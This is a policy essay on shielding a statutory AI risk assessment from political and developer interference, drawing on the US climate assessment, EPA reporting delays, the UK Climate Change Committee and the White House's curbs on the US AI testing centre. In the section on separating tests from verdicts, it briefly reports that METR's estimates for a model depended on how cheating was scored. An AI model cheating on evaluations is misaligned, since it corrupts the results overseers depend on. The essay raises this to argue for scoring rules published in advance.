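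The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires a council of federal officials to send the President and Congress a scientific assessment at least once every four years. The assessment must evaluate the findings of the government's climate research, discuss their uncertainties, analyse effects on areas from farming to human health, and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years. The clause, reproduced in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026), does not specify who should write or review the assessment, or where the public could read it.

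The first edition appeared in 2000, so the next was due in 2004. The Bush administration planned to publish 21 separate reports on narrower subjects instead. Environmental groups sued in November 2006, and the administration argued that it could decide how and when to report. In August 2007, a federal judge in California ruled that the deadline was binding and ordered an assessment by the end of May 2008. Officials published it on 29 May, about three and a half years late, and a fuller second edition followed in 2009.

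The judge could enforce the Act because it sets a definite interval. An AI mandate with a fixed date would allow the same kind of lawsuit, but this case took 18 months to produce a report, which would be far too long for AI.

Despite the deadline, on 28 April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed everyone who was writing the sixth edition. The dismissal email said officials were reconsidering the report's "scope" and gave no date for resuming work, according to AFP's *US climate assessment thrown into doubt as Trump dismisses authors* (2025). The government had already fired many of the programme's staff that month. At the end of June, the website that held the earlier editions went offline. NASA at first planned to host them, then decided it had no legal duty to do so because Congress had already received its copies.

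*The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026) reported in July that the White House has since revived the programme. Its new head is Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who often attacks mainstream climate science. *White House appoints climate science critic to lead key climate program* (Spring and Waldvogel) reports that the White House said the programme had served "political agendas instead of sound science" and would now fulfil its legal mandate. Critics replied that Wielicki had no training in climate science.

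An elected government can reasonably choose an official who shares its views, and Wielicki hasn't yet published anything that readers could judge. But his methods may differ a lot from past practice. He has been asking X users what to include, according to Common Dreams' *'Like Putting a Flat Earther in Charge of NASA'*, citing a Politico interview. Earlier editions also invited public comments, but large teams of scientists wrote them, and the programme's former leaders recall that nobody told the fifth edition's writers which science to consider. These practices were customs, so the new leadership can drop them without breaking the 1990 Act.

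The government also plans to amend the fifth edition, published in November 2023. The sixth is due by November 2027, and Wielicki may well deliver it on time. A court could then do little about a poor report, though it might still examine how officials chose the authors. Spring and Waldvogel mention that a court found the Energy Department broke the law by secretively assembling a group of sceptics for a separate climate report in 2025. An AI law should therefore also require public criteria for choosing authors and a published list of outside reviewers.

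Some of the dismissed scientists continued their work elsewhere. *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States* (2026), a journal article, draws on many of them to identify subjects with enough new research for a future assessment. They could do this because most climate evidence is public. Dismissed AI assessors would lose access to developers' confidential returns and could reconstruct very little from outside, which makes an AI assessment easier to end than a climate one.

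### The greenhouse gas data behind such reports

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires more than 8,000 facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. In September 2025, it proposed ending this requirement for nearly all types of facility. Some oil and gas operations would stay in the programme, but their reporting would stop until 2034.

The EPA has not finalized that proposal, so the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program still legally exists. However, facilities that were due to report their 2025 emissions by 31 March 2026 now have until 10 March 2027. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* explains that the agency moved the deadline twice, the second time without asking for public comment. Two environmental groups have sued over this. The EPA said that it needed time to read more than 50,000 comments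 on its proposal and that its electronic reporting system wasn't ready.

Those reasons may be true, since the agency has reorganised the office that runs the programme and lost almost a quarter of its workforce. But an agency can stop a data series by neglecting it as easily as by repealing a rule. A similar delay in an AI return would hide almost a year of progress. Legislators could prevent this by putting the reporting dates in the law and allowing one extension of at most 30 days.

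Businesses asked the EPA to keep all or part of its greenhouse gas reporting programme, and a Republican and a Democratic senator together urged it to withdraw its proposal to cut the programme. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) explains that companies use the figures to satisfy foreign governments and to show that their products are relatively clean. AI developers might defend a reporting requirement for similar reasons if insurers, foreign regulators or large customers accepted the reports as evidence of good practice, so assessors should design the reporting form with those users in mind.

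States can preserve part of a federal series, depending on how they wrote their own rules. New Jersey's rule for gas utilities refers to the federal measurement methods without naming a version, so it could become obsolete if the EPA repealed them. California's rule refers to the methods as they stood on particular dates, which protects it from later changes. A state that borrows a federal definition of the AI R&D automation share should also refer to the definition as it stood on a particular date. The state also needs a way to receive the data. Colorado used to rely on the EPA's reporting system and had to produce its own workbooks when the system wasn't ready.

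### The UK committee and its fixed reply date

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 gives the independent Climate Change Committee most of what the American assessment lacks. The committee must report to Parliament by 30 June each year on the government's progress in cutting emissions, and ministers must reply to Parliament by 15 October. Ministers can give the committee guidance about its work but can't direct what it puts in a report.

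Even an evasive reply is useful, because the committee can compare last year's promises with this year's results. By contrast, an American administration can receive the National Climate Assessment and never mention it again. The model mandate's 90-day reply would give an AI report some of the force of the committee's reports, provided the next edition recorded what had happened to each commitment.

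The committee is still vulnerable in other ways. Ministers choose its members and fund it. After its chair left in 2023, an interim chair led it for about two years. It also relies mainly on government emissions statistics, and a committee on AI would have no equivalent. A later Parliament could also repeal the Act, which the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to do in October 2025. Repeal would at least require a public debate and a vote, neither of which was needed to dismiss the American authors by email.

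### What happened to the American AI centre

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has had three names since 2023 because no statute defines it, and for now it depends on the administration's goodwill. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware noted that it still lacked permanent legal standing. On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved a bill from Representative Obernolte to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). After the November elections, Obernolte was still trying to get Congress to pass an AI bill that would do so.

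That goodwill has been unreliable. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, four days after he became director. Officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

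In June, administration officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. They also told it to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was "working closely together".

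The instruction was supposed to last while the order took effect, but the centre had still not resumed publishing in November, months after the framework was finished. Congress had begun asking why in August. Some results about cyber attacks may well be too dangerous to release, but the officials appear to have stopped publishing model assessments altogether, including comparisons that would help no attacker.

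Control then moved closer to the President. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would join the White House and answer to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. But the October report cited a White House official who confirmed and explained the planned move, so the general picture is probably right.

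The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. That report could be useful, but one-off advice from people the President appointed can't replace a regular series of tests.

An important drawback of an informal reporting line is that it can hide who is responsible. If a statute put the centre under the White House, Congress would know whom to question about a missing report. Under the present arrangement, the Commerce Department remains formally responsible, but someone else may be giving the instructions.

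### The case for keeping assessors close to ministers

The White House official justified the move by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the centre needed to be nearer to the President's staff who make decisions on AI. That reason has some merit. A tester who finds a dangerous ability needs someone to read the message the same day, and officials with no link to the President's staff can wait weeks for a meeting. Assessors who work near decision-makers also learn which questions matter to them, and can more easily get intelligence on who might misuse a model.

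Closeness can also bring money. CAISSI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, and supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. UK AISI is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, yet it has published results that embarrassed developers and warned of risks that ministers would probably have preferred not to discuss.

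So being inside a ministry doesn't always silence a testing body. But CAISI also published its findings while the administration was content to let it. UK AISI has no better legal protection than CAISI had, and a future British government could give it the same order. The British example shows that ministers can choose not to interfere, but their restraint is a weak basis for a series that has to last many years.

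Ministers can benefit from close contact with the assessing body without controlling the report's wording. The body could place a few staff in the White House to explain findings and answer questions, as long as those staff had no power to change the report. Legislators could also adopt a British rule that has generally limited ministers' early access to official statistics to 24 hours, which is enough time to prepare a response but not to rewrite a chapter.

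### Capture by developers

Developers can distort an assessment as badly as politicians can, usually with less publicity. *Capture* means that an official body gradually comes to serve the companies it is supposed to examine. This can happen without bribery, when assessors spend so much time with a company's staff that they start to share its view of what is normal.

The first difficulty is recruiting independent assessors, since few people know how to test a frontier model and many of them have worked for a developer. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Giving up the shares removed his financial interest, but he would still have had friends at the company and might have hoped to go back. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would leave the assessors unable to spot when a developer was misleading them.

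The agency should make recruits sell their shares in AI developers before they start, and bar them from assessing a former employer for two years. Staff who leave should have to wait a year before joining a developer, and the agency should pay them for some of that time, or good candidates will refuse the job. It should also publish all its staff's previous employers. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to rotate off after five years. AI assessors should probably switch to assessing a different developer every two years, because there are so few developers that relationships form quickly.

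Dependence on access is harder to see from outside. If a developer can choose when to supply a model, it may supply the next one late after an assessor writes a harsh paragraph. Staff can notice this pattern without anyone making a threat. Legal powers remove much of this pressure, but assessors will still want favours that the law doesn't require, such as an early conversation with the engineers. They should record the favours they receive and disclose them in the report.

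OpenAI's support for CAISI is a less obvious example. The company lobbied the administration to preserve the centre's power, and in its policy blueprint it asked for the centre to get more resources. This support may be sincere, since the centre has skilled testers, but OpenAI also benefits from a civilian tester that can't block a release, especially if the alternative is a security agency that might. An underfunded body shouldn't reject such help, but if its strongest political allies are the companies it tests, it can't risk offending them.

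The assessors' independence also depends on who pays them. A company that negotiates a fee for each evaluation can take its business elsewhere, so the evaluator has a reason to please it. A compulsory levy set by a formula in law is much safer, because the company has to pay regardless of the report's findings. But if the levy were based on revenue and one developer earned half the industry's revenue, that developer would provide half of the assessors' funding. The Treasury should therefore collect the levy and pass on a fixed sum, so that the assessors don't have to lay off staff if one company has a bad year or moves abroad. General taxation avoids depending on developers for money but leaves the budget to politicians.

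To help readers detect capture, the agency could publish how many changes developers requested to each edition, how many it accepted and whether any accepted change altered a conclusion. Most accepted changes would probably favour the companies, since a company rarely complains about an error that makes it look good. That pattern alone would be little evidence of capture, but a steady rise in altered conclusions would be much more worrying.

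### Separating the test from the verdict

One way to limit both kinds of influence is to have different officials set a test and judge its result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) does both for advanced cyber abilities under Executive Order 14409's framework. The paper argues that this concentrates authority without any outside check, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes.

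The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of the MITRE Corporation, are nonprofits that work under long-term government contracts. They have secure buildings and experience with AI and cyber security. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as federal agencies now approve cloud services after an outside assessor has examined them.

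This answers part of Representative Josh Gottheimer's objection that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The centres have the clearances, though they would need more staff to test every frontier model. Gottheimer's bill would make the separation more important. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, and could generally deploy them only after following the agency's recommendations. An error in the agency's test could then keep a safe product off the market or let a dangerous one through.

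The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and money. It gives less attention to the centres' dependence on the Defense Department, which would sponsor them and also contains the NSA. A centre that often contradicted the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. Contract centres are therefore better protected from developers' influence than from the government's. Congress could improve the proposal by funding the work through a different department and having the centre send its findings to the relevant committees and the NSA at the same time.

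A standing assessment gives no pass or fail grade, but it has the same weakness. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. Anyone who could choose the scoring rule after seeing the results could choose the headline result. One group should therefore set the tests and scoring rules and publish them in advance, except for the secret questions, and another group should interpret the results. If the second group thinks a rule was wrong, it can explain why in the report, but it should still print the figure produced by the published rule.

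### Who should write the report

| Host | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry, such as CAISSI or UK AISI | By agreement, unless the ministry has legal powers | Strong if it can pay enough | Weak; ministers control staff and publication | Fast |
| Statutory agency, such as the Energy Information Administration | Strongest if it has its own power to demand data | Builds up over years | Depends on the wording of the law | Slow to create, then fast |
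| Independent committee, such as the Climate Change Committee | Through other bodies | Senior but often part-time | Strong on content; weaker on appointments and money | Suited to yearly reports |
| Research centre under contract | Whatever its sponsor arranges, including secret material | Strong on technical tests | Good from developers; weaker from its sponsor | Fast once it has a contract |
| International panel, such as the International AI Safety Report | Mostly published evidence | Broadest | Good from any one government | Slow |

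No host does well on everything. An international panel is the hardest for one government to capture, but developers don't have to answer its questions. A government can set up a ministry unit quickly, but could also close it at short notice.

The best arrangement is probably a statutory agency that collects the data and runs the tests, with a small independent committee that signs the findings. The agency needs legal powers and a permanent staff, while the committee mainly needs judgement and the right to publish. Contract centres could repeat the most important tests. The main drawback is delay, since the two bodies might disagree about a draft. The agency could therefore publish the quarterly figures on its own, and the committee could work only on the annual report.

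Long, staggered terms can make a committee harder to take over. If seven members serve seven-year terms and one leaves each year, a president could appoint four, a majority, in a single term. With nine members on nine-year terms, four would be a minority. But staggered terms help only if the president can't dismiss the remaining members. The newsletter writer mirandacgreen reports in *New Leader of Major US Climate Program Doesn’t Believe the Science* that Trump fired all 22 members of the National Science Board, who serve staggered six-year terms. In 2025, the Supreme Court also let him remove several officials while their lawsuits continued, even though Congress had tried to protect them from dismissal.

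Congress could avoid this weakness by placing the committee in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves for 15 years, and the President can't dismiss him. A committee there could freely report what an administration would prefer to hide. It probably couldn't force companies to supply data, because under the Constitution only officials whom Congress can't remove may enforce laws. The agency would have to do that and give the committee full access to the data.

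Whichever host legislators choose, they should protect the report against the particular things that governments have already tried.

| Interference | Where it happened | Protection in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the authors | National Climate Assessment, 2025 | Authors stay until their edition is out, except for misconduct that officials document to Congress |
| Blocking publication | CAISI, 2026 | The assessors publish the report themselves on the legal date |
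| Removing or rewriting old editions | National Climate Assessment, 2025 and 2026 | The Library of Congress keeps every edition online, and officials add corrections as dated supplements |
| Postponing the data | Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, 2026 | Reporting dates in the statute, with one short extension |
| Leaving the top job empty | CAISSI, 2026 | A career deputy takes over with full powers until a successor starts |

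The law should also specify who can sue if an edition is late. Otherwise, a court may spend months deciding that before it considers the delay itself. The assessors should send Congress a complete draft 60 days before the publication date, with any secrets in the annexes. If an administration then dismissed all the assessors, a committee chair would still have the draft.
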